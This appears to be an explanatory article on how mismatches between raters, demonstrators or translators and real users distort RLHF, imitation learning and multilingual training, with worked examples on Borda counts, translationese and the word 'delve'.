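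Reinforcement learning can turn a moderate error into an extreme one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey applying voting theory to RLHF, points out that when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weak, even small differences in score can shift a lot of probability. Here the raters' votes give answer 1 a score lead of log(0.76/0.24), or about 1.15. If the two answers start out equally likely and the penalty strength β is 0.1, the ideal RLHF solution gives answer 1 more than 99.99% of the time. The users' votes would have put answer 1 behind by 0.08, and the same training would have produced it about 31% of the time.

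### A bound on the error in the target population

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a ceiling on how badly a model can do in the target population. They considered classifiers that give each input one of two labels, such as filters that mark email as spam. Write ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) for the error rates of a classifier h on source and target data, and let 𝓗 be the set of classifiers the learner can choose from. Leaving aside a term that shrinks as the sample grows,

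ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

where λ is the smallest value of ε_S(h′) + ε_T(h′) that any single classifier h′ in 𝓗 can achieve. This is the lowest joint error.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how differently the source and target inputs are distributed. Any two classifiers in 𝓗 disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two fractions across all pairs of classifiers. It doesn't depend on labels, so a developer can estimate it from prompts alone.

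The proof compares h with h*, the classifier whose source and target errors have the lowest sum, λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target inputs. That rate differs by at most ½ d(S, T) from the rate at which they disagree on source inputs. They can disagree on a source input only if at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

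Conditional shift keeps λ above zero because no classifier can satisfy two populations that want different labels for the same input. Suppose that contractors and customers send identical prompts and disagree about the labels for 10% of them, while the members of each population agree with one another. Every classifier is wrong for at least one population on those prompts, so λ is at least 0.1. A classifier that matches the contractors perfectly has a source error of 0, and the divergence is also 0. Its error among customers is 0.1, which equals the ceiling. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that λ is zero if both populations want the same labels and 𝓗 contains a classifier that gives them.

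A developer cannot estimate λ without labels from the target population. High accuracy on new judgements by the same raters shows that the source error is small, and using real customer prompts keeps the divergence small, but neither gives information about λ. Ben-David and colleagues expected inputs to have nearly the same labels in the source and target. That expectation is reasonable for spam, since people mostly agree on what spam is, but much less safe for refusals or political questions.

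When people within a population disagree, λ also includes that ordinary disagreement. A simpler bound in the same paper avoids this by replacing λ with the average difference between the source's and the target's responses. It uses a stricter measure of divergence, which is still zero when the inputs are identical. In the two-group example, a model that always predicts answer 1 gets 24% of the raters' judgements wrong. Adding the 0.28 difference in responses gives 0.52, which is exactly its error among users.

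### Win rates and average benefit

Recruiting raters who match the users would remove the gap between 0.76 and 0.48. The trained model might still fail to do what is best for users on average, because a vote records which answer someone prefers but not how much the choice matters to them.

In a hypothetical population, 60% of people get 2 more points of utility from answer 1 than from answer 2, and the other 40% get 4 fewer. Utility is how good an answer is for a person, measured on the same scale as the Bradley–Terry scores. The raters are a perfect sample of the users.

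win rate of answer 1 = 0.6 × sigmoid(2) + 0.4 × sigmoid(−4) ≈ 0.536

mean utility of answer 1 = 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4

Answer 1 wins 53.6% of the comparisons and gets the higher score, although answer 2 would be better on average. If the minority's loss doubled to 8 points, mean utility would fall to −2, but the win rate would fall only to 52.9%, because the minority already votes against answer 1 nearly every time. The win rate would also be 53.6% in a population where everyone gained 0.14 points, so anonymous single votes are not enough to tell the two populations apart.

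In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when there are more answers, Bradley–Terry training with "hidden context" ranks them by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats a randomly drawn alternative. Hidden context is anything that influences a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or, if a developer merges judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness, the criterion the rater was applying.

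The survey by Halpern and colleagues contains a short proof. At the lowest loss, no small change to the score of answer a can help. Setting the slope to zero gives

average over b of P(a beats b) = average over b of sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

The left side is the Borda count of a. The right side is an increasing function of r(a), and the same function for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

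Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the result with an imaginary assistant that helps school students apply to college. Its developer asks customers whether they want information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. Most customers come from richer families and would rather see something else, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less. The richer students benefit slightly, but some of the poorer ones may never find out how they could afford to go.

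With three or more answers, the ranking can favour one that nobody likes very much. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that DPO also follows the Borda count, and give an example about summaries of different lengths. The three types of user are equally common:

| Summary | Utility to type A | Utility to type B | Utility to type C | Mean |
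|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest mean utility, yet it wins about 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others. Types A and C narrowly prefer it to the short one, and types B and C narrowly prefer it to the long one. The strong preferences of A and B count only slightly more than these mild ones.

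Borda counts also depend on which alternatives the raters saw. Another example from Shirali and colleagues has two equally common types of user and three answers. Raising the third answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with infinite data and no change in the users' preferences.

Shirali and colleagues then used a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They used the responses to infer utilities for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The Borda count put "not too likely" first, although no group ranked it first, and modestly changing how often each option appeared as an alternative changed the winner. The example shows that real opinions can produce the effect, but not how often it occurs in RLHF, because the utilities come from an assumed model of how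 people choose and survey options aren't chatbot answers.

Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers, and some developers may prefer a dull summary that everyone tolerates to one that a third of users love. But with only two answers, as in the 60–40 example, there is no compromise to select and the majority wins. Mean utility is also a disputable goal, because it treats a gain to one person as cancelling an equal loss to another. More egalitarian measures give extra weight to those who do badly.

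The theorem requires that every answer can have its own score. A real reward model computes all its scores with the same parameters, so improving its fit on common comparisons can worsen its fit on rare ones. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which a reward model with a restricted form gives a higher score to an answer that every rater ranked lower.

### How much average utility RLHF can lose

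Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how large these losses can become. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the model the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that some population gets half the average utility it could have had. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and someone whose utilities for two answers differ by u votes for the one they prefer with probability sigmoid(ηu), so a higher η means more reliable votes.

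If each person supplies only one comparison, some loss is unavoidable, because every method has a distortion of at least about η/2 for large η. At η = 5, where a person whose utilities for two answers differ as much as possible votes for the better one 99.3% of the time, the minimum distortion is about 2.5. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many repeated votes per person are enough to recover average utility.

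RLHF does worse than this minimum. If nothing limits how far the model can drift from its starting point, RLHF's distortion is at least about η and at most of order η². Gölz and colleagues constructed cases where the distortion grows exponentially with η when drift is limited. They found that Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, keeps the distortion near η/2 with or without the limit. Instead of using scores, this method searches for the model with the highest worst-case win rate against any rival model.

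*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) presents standard RLHF more favourably, tracing the exponential losses to a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model tends to write. The paper analyses RLHF with clipping, which caps extreme scores. In a representative case, the distortion is roughly proportional to ηB, where B bounds the difference between the two distributions of answers on a logarithmic scale. If people compare answers drawn from the starting model itself, the distortion is of order η, which is within a constant factor of the best any method can do. A developer who trains on PRISM, whose answers came from other models, has more reason to worry about this mismatch than one who collects fresh comparisons of the current model's answers.

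Oko and colleagues study a mismatch between sets of answers. A developer who removes it may still have a separate mismatch between raters and users. In the two-group example, the raters' share would still be 0.76 even if both answers came straight from the starting model. The 60–40 example is also compatible with the new result, because a distortion of order η still allows a majority with a mild preference to outvote a minority with much more at stake.

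### Demonstrators who see more than the learner

The students voting on the Pell Grant knew their families' incomes, but the reward model had no data on them. Demonstrators can likewise act on information that never reaches the learner. *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift* (Etesami and Geiger, 2020) gives an example from self-driving cars. Developers of these cars have used drones to record human drivers on highways. In the example, the demonstrator is a car in the fast lane, and a second car is ahead of it in the slower lane. When the second car's indicator light comes on, the demonstrator brakes and the second car pulls out. The drone's recordings do not include the light.

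Say the light comes on in 10% of such encounters. In the recordings, the second car pulls out whenever the demonstrator brakes, and only then. A learner could infer that the second car reacts to the car behind it, and that maintaining speed will keep the lane clear. But the second car would still pull out in 10% of encounters, sometimes straight into the learner's path. The light is a confounder, a hidden common cause of both cars' movements.

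Simply copying the demonstrator is no safer. The average response in the recordings is to brake in 10% of encounters, and training recovers exactly this average. But an imitator that can't see the light brakes at random. It fails to brake in 90% of the encounters where the other car pulls out, or 9% of all encounters. The demonstrator never made this mistake. In symbols, with a for the action, x for what the learner sees and u for what only the demonstrator sees,

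p(a | x) = Σ_u p(u | x) · p(a | x, u)

This is the same averaging that happens with groups of raters. It loses the connection between the light and the brake even when the demonstrator is exactly the right person to copy.

Etesami and Geiger show that a developer who knows how each sensor responds to the true state of the road can sometimes recover the missing connection. The recordings then give linear equations for the demonstrator's behaviour, which can have a single solution if there are enough distinct readings. When the sensors don't detect the indicator light at all, there are fewer readings than states, and many explanations fit the recordings equally well.

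Extra inputs can make a confounded imitator worse. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) simulated an ant-like robot walking through a maze. The expert sees which way its body is facing, but the imitator has only a compass, and a hidden wind disturbs both the compass and the walk. In the demonstrations, an eastward gust may turn the needle east just as the expert turns right, so the imitator learns to turn right whenever the needle points east. When the wind changes, the imitator walks into walls. Standard imitation methods, which used the compass along with every other input, had almost no success across the simulated tasks.

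Tagor and colleagues' own methods achieved about 90% of the expert's success rate on average. They use a causal diagram, a map of which variables influence which, to exclude misleading inputs such as the compass. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a graphical test that uses such a diagram to determine whether direct copying can work at all. Both approaches require a correct diagram. The designers of a simulation can draw one because they built the maze, but nobody has a comparable diagram of why a contractor prefers one paragraph to another.

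Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, study a more realistic version of the problem. A doctor treats a patient partly on an impression of how ill the patient is, while the learner has only vital signs and laboratory results. Copying the doctor from these measurements is often sensible if the hospital, patients and equipment stay the same. In another hospital, with differently calibrated devices, it can produce a bias that more demonstrations do not remove. Bo and Ghassami propose that the learner instead choose the action the doctor would take most often for a given recorded state, as the hidden part of the patient's condition varies across the population. On partly simulated patient data, their method performed better than ordinary copying when conditions changed. It still cannot match the doctor's decision for each patient,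 because the doctor's impression is not in the data.

It also matters whether the demonstrator could see the hidden factor. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes privileged information, which the expert sees and uses, from noise, which disturbs the expert's actions unseen. A learner can sometimes infer privileged information from earlier events. For example, a driver's gentle braking over the past few seconds may suggest a wet road. The learner should avoid copying noise.

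Written demonstrations may have the same weakness. A contractor might look up a drug's dose before writing it into an answer. The training data includes the prompt and the answer but not the search. A model without access to the source may then learn to state precise doses whether or not it knows them. A better-informed contractor would not solve this problem and might make it worse.

All these errors differ from the compounding errors of imitation learning, which can occur even when the demonstrator is the right person and the learner sees everything relevant. A small mistake takes the learner somewhere the demonstrator never went, where it makes a larger mistake. Tagor and colleagues observed this after excluding the misleading inputs. Plain copying reached 89% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze of about 300 steps, 71% in a large maze of about 700 steps, and 31% in a humanoid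 robot task of more than 1,000 steps. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) discuss a standard remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*. DAgger lets the learner act and asks the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches. If the expert comes from the wrong population, DAgger will collect that population's answers in more situations.

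## Translated text as training data

A person or program that translates an English answer into Swedish is also a demonstrator. Both work from an English text, while a Swede who answers the question directly does not. The training data usually leaves out the English, so a model trained on the translations cannot distinguish the choices that came from it and copies them as ordinary Swedish.

Developers train models on translated text because few languages have large instruction datasets written by native speakers. Translated text also enters training data unintentionally, since much of the web text in smaller languages is machine-translated, as Kunz (2026) notes in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*.

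### What translation leaves behind

The linguist Martin Gellerstam studied Swedish novels translated from English, and in 1986 introduced the word "translationese" for the features that distinguish translated text from text originally written in the same language. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) repeats one of his classic examples. A translator may turn "a silly thing happened" word for word into "en fånig sak hände", although "något fånigt hände" ("something silly happened") is more idiomatic Swedish. Each such sentence is harmless, but the pattern becomes more common in translated novels than in novels originally written in Swedish. Linguists call such traces of the source language "interference".

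Other features appear regardless of the source language. In 1993 Mona Baker described translations as simpler, more explicit and more conventional than other texts. If the original reads "The shop was shut. We trudged home," a translation that amounts to "The shop was shut, so we walked home" shows two of these tendencies. Replacing "trudged" with the plainer "walked" is simplification, and adding "so" is explicitation, because it states a connection that the original left to the reader.

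A good translation can have all these features. Gellerstam did not regard translationese as a general sign of poor quality, and readers of a novel or a contract may never notice it. Translationese matters more when a model learns a language from translations, because the model learns what is normal from how often each pattern occurs.

### How a classifier recognises a translation

In 2011 Moshe Koppel and Noam Ordan showed that a simple classifier can distinguish translated text from original text and identify the language it was translated from. They called the variety produced by each source language a "dialect" of translationese, although these dialects have no native speakers.

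In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), Valentini, Wright and colleagues trained classifiers of this kind for five languages. For German, they cut speeches from the European Parliament into chunks of about 2,000 tokens, half originally in German and half translated from English by people. The classifier counts features such as function words ("the", "also", "of") and sequences of parts of speech, multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results. It classified 99.8% of the German chunks correctly. Accuracy was about as high for Spanish, Greek and English, but only 87.5% for Pashto, where the texts came from Wikipedia and some of the "original" articles may have been translations.

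Translated text is probably harder to detect than the near-perfect scores suggest. On a version of the parliamentary data limited to confirmed native speakers, accuracy fell to 96.7% for German, 94.2% for English and 88.5% for Spanish. The German and Spanish classifiers had less training text than before, but the English one had the same amount, so some of its earlier success must have come from quirks of the corpus.

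The most useful clues for telling translations from original texts are mundane. Valentini and colleagues quote earlier results for single features, where guessing would score 50%. Average sentence length gives 65% accuracy, variety of vocabulary 72%, and the frequencies of individual function words 96%. In German, frequent use of "auch" ("also") was the strongest sign of an original text. Human readers mostly notice odd words instead, and Kunz cites a study in which classifiers spotted translations better than professional translators did.

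Valentini and colleagues then had two language models write parliamentary speeches directly in German. The classifier labelled 60.2% of the chunks from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 37.6% of those from Llama 3.3 as translations. A native German reader who checked a small sample of single sentences flagged none of Gemini's. The models may have learned to write this way from translated training text, or they may process German partly through English. Greek and Pashto output looked less translated than German and Spanish output. This fits the first explanation, since the web probably holds less text translated from English into Greek and Pashto, but the freer word order of these two languages could also explain it. The classifier also flagged some text that the models wrote in English, so it may partly detect machine writing in general.

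Machine translation researchers had already encountered translationese in their test sets. They sometimes tested German-to-English systems on sentences that had been written in English and then translated into German. The input was simplified German with traces of English syntax, and the task was only to turn it back into English. Kunz notes that translated test sets tend to be easier than native ones and so inflate scores. The same problem now affects tests of multilingual assistants, since many of these tests are translated from English.

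### Literal references and how to repair them

Language models read a great deal of natural prose in pre-training, so Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Literalism*, asked why their translations are still so literal. They had several models translate 200 English documents into Chinese and 100 German documents into English. Three professional translators marked every stretch that sounded unnatural because its sentence structure or a phrase followed the source too closely. For example, one model translated "cats suffer night blindness" with a verb for "suffer" that Chinese speakers don't normally use for an illness. The translationese span ratio, or TSR, is then

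TSR = length of unnatural stretches / length of the whole translation

averaged over the three translators. Li and colleagues counted a document as seriously affected if its TSR was above 0.2. By this standard, 45% of the Chinese translations and 51% of the English ones had a serious problem. For Chinese, the share was 36% for ALMA-13B, a specialised translation model, and 76% for the general chat model Mistral-7B.

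Asking for natural style in the prompt did not reliably help, and in one comparison it raised GPT-4's share from 50% to 53%. Asking GPT-4 to polish a translation it had already written worked much better, cutting the share from 43% to 25% in another comparison. GPT-4 could evidently write more naturally than it did when asked to translate.

Li and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuning data was causing the literal translations. When the translators marked 500 examples from ALMA's training set in the same way, 40.4% of the English–Chinese reference translations and 34.2% of the German–English ones had a TSR above 0.2. The model is trained to reproduce these references, so if it fits them well, it will learn to translate literally.

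To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on three versions of the same training set of about 31,600 sentence pairs. One kept the original references, one replaced them with new GPT-4 translations, and one had GPT-4 polish the originals. The translators ranked the resulting models' output from 1 (best) to 3. Li and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 12 means that predicting the next token was, on average, as uncertain as picking from 12 equally likely options.

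| References used in training | Rank, English–Chinese | Rank, German–English | Perplexity, English–Chinese | Perplexity, German–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.3 | 2.3 | 13.8 | 15.0 |
| New translations by GPT-4 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 14.3 | 14.4 |
| Originals polished by GPT-4 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 11.9 | 13.8 |

The middle row separates the effect of polishing from the general benefit of learning from a stronger model. GPT-4's own direct translations helped only a little. Polishing did not make the translations less accurate, as an automatic estimate of their quality rose slightly for both translation directions. Polishing the training data also lowered perplexity more than having GPT-4 polish an ordinary model's finished translations. In a further experiment, perplexity fell for all four additional languages, for example from 56.5 to 44.0 for English–German.

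Filtering is a repair that takes fewer resources. Li and colleagues scored each reference with a pre-trained model and discarded those with the highest perplexity. Discarding 20% improved naturalness and estimated quality. Naturalness kept improving up to about 40%, but discarding more lowered both.

High perplexity is an imperfect sign of translationese, however. Clumsy literal phrases raise it, but simplification and conventional wording can make a translation more predictable than lively native prose. A perplexity filter could therefore keep a bland translation and discard a good but unusual idiom. The translators' rankings don't depend on perplexity, so they are better evidence that polishing works. But polishing replaces one demonstrator with another, since the model learns GPT-4's idea of natural Chinese. Developers can also leave literal references in the data and tag them as translations.

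*The Art of Asking*, a 2025 paper on multilingual training data, applies a similar rewriting step to translated prompts. Such prompts cause covariate shift when real users would phrase their questions differently, whereas translated answers cause conditional shift. After the rewriting, an automatic translation score fell in seven of 12 languages and rose most for Basque, which started with the lowest score. The score measures how closely a prompt matches the English original, so a fall may only mean that the rewriter moved away from literal wording, as intended.

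### The pull of the English sentence

Kunz and colleagues measured how an English source affects a model's choice between literal and idiomatic Swedish. They collected 600 lines from film and television subtitles for which OPUS-MT, a small translation program, produced recognisable translationese. A native speaker wrote a more idiomatic version of each translation. For "poor little thing", said to comfort someone, OPUS-MT produced "stackars lilla sak", but Swedes use "sak" for objects rather than people. A common alternative is "din stackare", roughly "you poor one".

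For each pair of Swedish sentences, Kunz and colleagues calculated the average log probability per token that a model assigned to each version, and counted the version with the higher average as the model's choice. Given only the Swedish sentences, 16 models chose the idiomatic version between 46% and 58% of the time. When the prompt also included the English line and an instruction to translate it, the share fell by 7 to 17 percentage points for every model. The largest Gemma 3 model tested then had the highest share for single sentences, 48.7%.

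Earlier lines of dialogue helped the models recover some of the loss. With five preceding lines, the same Gemma model chose the idiomatic version 57% of the time. These lines may show what an expression means, such as whether "dope" refers to drugs or describes a stylish watch. Even with ten preceding lines, most models chose the literal version more often than the idiomatic one.

Kunz and colleagues attribute the drop to the English sentence, but the prompts that added this sentence also added the instruction to translate, which may account for part of the drop. The percentages come from lines chosen because OPUS-MT got them wrong, so they are not an estimate of how often models choose literal wording in general.

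GPT-5's translations were harder to improve on. The annotators found them as good as the human version in about 40% of cases and better in another 6%. In the other cases, they had problems, mainly subtle changes of meaning or words a Swede would not have chosen. A model that assigned a higher probability to GPT-5's wording was therefore not always making a mistake.

A developer who uses a language model to build Swedish training data can have it translate English answers or answer questions given in Swedish. Translation probably produces more literal Swedish, because the English wording is in the model's context while it writes.

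### English learned from 24 languages

Studies of existing models can't separate the effects of translated text from those of everything else in pre-training. Kunz therefore trained small models from scratch, each on English that the model Gemma 3 27B had translated from one of 24 languages. A comparison model trained on the same amount of native English. Each model had 125 million parameters and was trained on either 100 megabytes of text (about 17 million words) or one gigabyte.

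Translating into English is the reverse of what most developers need, but English has better tests. The two tests used were perplexity on native English web pages, where lower is better, and BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence contains a grammatical error. A model scores a point on BLiMP when it assigns the correct sentence a higher average probability, so guessing would give 50%.

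| Training text | Web perplexity, 100 MB | Web perplexity, 1 GB | Grammar score, 100 MB | Grammar score, 1 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native English | 29.1 | 15.3 | 67.1% | 75.4% |
| Translated from Swedish | 38.2 | 21.0 | 67.7% | 74.4% |
| Translated from Hungarian | 44.6 | 23.1 | 65.1% | 72.9% |
| Translated from Tamil | 46.8 | 25.2 | 67.5% | 73.5% |
| Translated from Javanese | 47.0 | 24.7 | 65.3% | 69.0% |

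Every model trained on translations had a higher perplexity than the native model of the same size, on these web pages and on three other kinds of text. The web test exaggerates the gap because the native model's training text came from the same collection as the test pages. On news text, the native model beat the best model trained on translations by less than two points with one gigabyte of training text. The translated corpora also had smaller vocabularies, with 350,000 to 611,000 distinct words in 100 megabytes, compared with 836,000 in native English.

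Grammar suffered less, and with 100 megabytes, some models trained on translated text matched the native one. With a gigabyte, the native model beat them all, though it led the Swedish one by only a point. At this size, models did better on grammar when the source language had a syntax more like that of English (the correlation was 0.61). The quality of Gemma's translations did not predict grammar scores, but it was the best predictor of perplexity. A better translation system might therefore make a model's English more fluent without correcting its grammar.

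The topics of the texts also differed between source languages. The corpus translated from Telugu, for instance, contained an unusually large number of personal names. Kunz could not fully separate the effects of language structure from those of topic, and correlations across about 20 languages are imprecise.

Kunz's other test supports Koppel and Ordan's idea of dialects. A model trained on English translated from one language tended to have lower perplexity on English translated from another when the two source languages had similar syntax. The correlation was weak (about −0.2) but consistent at both sizes. Traces of the source language remained after translation by a modern language model and then a full round of training.

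### Idioms lost in instruction tuning

Most developers meet the problem later, when they use translated examples to teach a model already trained on native text to follow instructions. Kunz (2026), in *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly*, tested three Swedish models before and after this step. Two had 135 million parameters each. One of these was trained from scratch on Swedish, and the other was an English model trained further on Swedish text. The third was AI Sweden Llama, an 8-billion-parameter English model trained further on Scandinavian text.

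The tests again used pairs of sentences, and in 479 pairs one sentence contained a Swedish idiom and the other a plausible variant. Swedes compare apples with pears, for example, so a sentence about apples and oranges is the wrong choice. Other pairs came from a popular book on English influence in Swedish and matched a literal translation with a more idiomatic phrase. From these, Kunz used the pairs of equal length in which the idiomatic phrase was clearly better, which left 98 for the small models and 134 for the large one. The table gives the percentage of correct choices before and after instruction tuning.

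| Test | Small model, from scratch | Small model, from English | AI Sweden Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idioms | 63 → 49 | 82 → 68 | 94 → 89 |
| Idiomatic against literal phrases | 58 → 50 | 69 → 50 | 82 → 60 |
| Word choice in learners' essays | 77 → 73 | 86 → 81 | 90 → 87 |
| Swapped or missing words | 90 → 86 | 96 → 94 | 99 → 98 |

AI Sweden Llama kept its grammar almost intact, but its score on idiomatic phrases dropped from 110 of 134 pairs to 80. Both small models' scores fell to the level of guessing. The decline began early in tuning, so using fewer translated examples may not prevent it. The small models declined even though Kunz told the translating model to write natural, idiomatic Swedish and a check of 20 conversations found little obvious translationese.

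Kunz had no comparison model tuned on instructions written by Swedes. Instruction datasets tend to be formal, and many idioms are more common in speech than in writing, so native instructions might also have lowered some of these scores. The results therefore don't show how much of the change after tuning on translated data came from the translation.

In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) started from a model trained on a lot of native Norwegian text and made two versions of it using the same translated prompts. The first version trained on translated answers. The second generated eight answers of its own to each prompt and trained by reinforcement learning on a judge model's scores. Five native speakers compared the fluency of the two versions on 100 new prompts. The second version won 67.5% of the comparisons, counting ties as half a win. The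 speakers judged about a third of the pairs equally fluent, and the rest differed mostly because of occasional translationese in the first version's answers.

The judge did not need to write good Norwegian. Samuel and colleagues tried eight judges with fluency scores from 39 to 84 out of 100, and the models trained with them all scored between 92 and 94. The judge only scores answers, so its prose never enters the training data. At least for style, someone who writes a language badly may do less harm as a rater than as a demonstrator.

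The main comparison changed both the data and the training method, but a smaller experiment changed only the language of the data. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained briefly on 1,000 English conversations to learn the format of a chat. When Samuel and colleagues machine-translated these conversations into Norwegian, the final fluency score was 91.0 instead of 94.2. The difference is modest, but it came from only 1,000 examples and persisted after reinforcement learning. This experiment compares translations with English, so it doesn't show how well native Norwegian conversations would have done.

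### Content that translation cannot supply

An American dataset translated into Chinese still contains questions about American taxes, holidays and school grades. Chinese users ask about other subjects, which the dataset won't cover however good the translation is.

In *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effects of missing content from those of bad wording. Their native examples came from Aya, a project where volunteers wrote prompts and answers in their own languages. For Chinese, they fine-tuned models on either about 3,900 native examples or the same number of Aya's English examples translated by Google Translate or Cohere's Command R. They did the same for Spanish and Russian.

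Native data gave better results on some tests but not others. When trained on native data, Qwen 1.5 7B scored 72.3% on CMMLU, a Chinese exam that includes questions about Chinese culture, compared with 68.4% and 67.6% when trained on the two translated versions. On XQuAD, where the model must extract answers from a passage, native training gave 34.9% exact matches and the translated versions gave 24.9% and 22.0%. Results on translated school mathematics and a translated multiple-choice exam showed no consistent difference. A developer who used only those last two tests would conclude that translated instructions were good enough.

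To find the cause of the gap, Chen and colleagues translated the native Chinese examples into English and back again. These round-trip examples kept the volunteers' subject matter but picked up the defects of translation. The gap then splits into two parts:

native − translated = (native − round trip) + (round trip − translated)

For Qwen 1.5 7B with Google Translate, the 4.7-point gap on CMMLU splits into 1.8 points from translation damage and 2.9 points from the difference in content.

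Chen and colleagues conclude that missing local knowledge probably matters more than bad wording. Their scores support this, but only narrowly. Across both translation systems and the four models with complete figures, content accounts for 1.4 points on average and translation damage for 1.1, and content is larger in seven of the eight cases. The round trip involves two translations, so it overstates the damage that one would do. But "content" includes every difference between what English and Chinese volunteers wrote, such as the length of their answers. A Russian test gave mixed results, perhaps because Aya had only 423 Russian examples. CMMLU is also a multiple-choice exam, and a model can choose the right option without being able to write natural Chinese.

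Lowering the learning rate, so that each training step changes the model less, can reduce the harm. When Chen and colleagues cut it to a hundredth of its usual value, native and translated data gave nearly identical results on CMMLU, probably because the model stayed close to what it had learned in pre-training. But on XQuAD, Qwen 1.5 7B lost part of the benefit of native data at this setting, and its score with native data fell from 34.9% to 30.7%.

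Pre-training on native text is another way to supply local knowledge. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge* (2025) covers people and events that translated tests tend to leave out. Models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with good coverage of Swedish did as well as a much larger multilingual model. Further training on Swedish text greatly improved recall of these facts, but models also lost some of their earlier knowledge.

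### When translations are worth having

Without translated text, there is often very little text to train on. Kunz's experiment with 24 source languages gives a rough idea of how much translated text can make up for a lack of native text. Nineteen of the languages had enough material for a full gigabyte of translated English, and all 19 resulting models had lower perplexity and higher grammar scores than the model trained on 100 megabytes of native English. Ten times as much text outweighed the effects of translation. A small language would probably need more translated text to get the same benefit, because translation systems handle English better than almost any other language.

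Kunz also describes a 2024 study by Meet Doshi and colleagues in which adding text translated from English improved models for Indian languages. In its control experiments, models trained on text translated into English were worse at judging grammar than models trained on native English. These results are compatible because translated text can usefully supplement native text when a language has little of it, even though it can be a poor substitute when native text is plentiful.

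Instruction data is hard to obtain for some African languages. *InstructLR* (2025) describes a way to build instruction datasets in Zarma, Bambara and Fulfulde. Native speakers rated models without such data between 1.1 and 1.6 out of 5. A model tuned on machine-translated instructions wrote fluently, but native speakers still preferred the one tuned on InstructLR's data. On Zarma, InstructLR's model scored 22.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference answers, compared with 13.5 for the model tuned on translated data. Machine translation was therefore a workable starting point in these languages, but InstructLR's method worked better.

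*Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes models for Wolof, a West African language, trained on native and bilingual material along with machine-translated instructions, which added scale and a wider range of tasks. Two native speakers first checked a sample of 50 translated sentences. The developers used Aya's few thousand Wolof instructions by native speakers only to test the finished models. On a translated test, the models might have scored well for the same unnatural Wolof they had learned from translated instructions.

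## Regional English and the word "delve"

A person's written English may show where they learned it, whether in Lagos or Manila, and a model could pick up these regional features from the people who train it. The best-known suspected case is the word "delve". In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) counted words in PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts, and found that "delves" rose from 0.2 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.4 in early 2024. It was one of 21 words, along with "intricate", "underscores" and "realm", that rose sharply without an obvious cause and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more often than human scientists.

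Alex Hern offered an explanation in The Guardian in April 2024. He wrote that "delve" is much more frequent in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States, and that workers training the systems had provided examples in the same kind of language. He described the result as "an AI system that writes slightly like an African" (quoted in Ugwuanyi, 2026, *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*).

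If Hern is right, "delve" is a simple case of conditional shift, since the workers and most users would choose different words for the same prompt. But his explanation holds only if the word is more common in the workers' English than in the users', if the workers pass the habit on through their answers or judgements, and if training makes it strong enough to notice.

### Where people write "delve"

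Ugwuanyi searched the NOW corpus, a collection of online news from many countries since 2010, for the phrase "delve into". The highest rates were in Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Nigeria and Ghana were not at the top. Across the whole corpus, the phrase appeared about 1.5 to 1.7 times per million words from 2018 to 2022, then jumped to 4.7 in 2023, just after ChatGPT's release.

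Ugwuanyi concludes that corpus evidence does not support Hern's claim. The search undermines the idea that "delve" is especially African. But a country can rank below Malaysia and still use the word more than Britain or the United States, and Ugwuanyi gives no figures for individual countries. The corpus also contains news rather than business letters. Some of it dates from after 2022, so a high rate in one country may partly reflect journalists' use of ChatGPT. An Asian origin also remains possible, since the most common nationalities among InstructGPT's surveyed contractors were Filipino and Bangladeshi.

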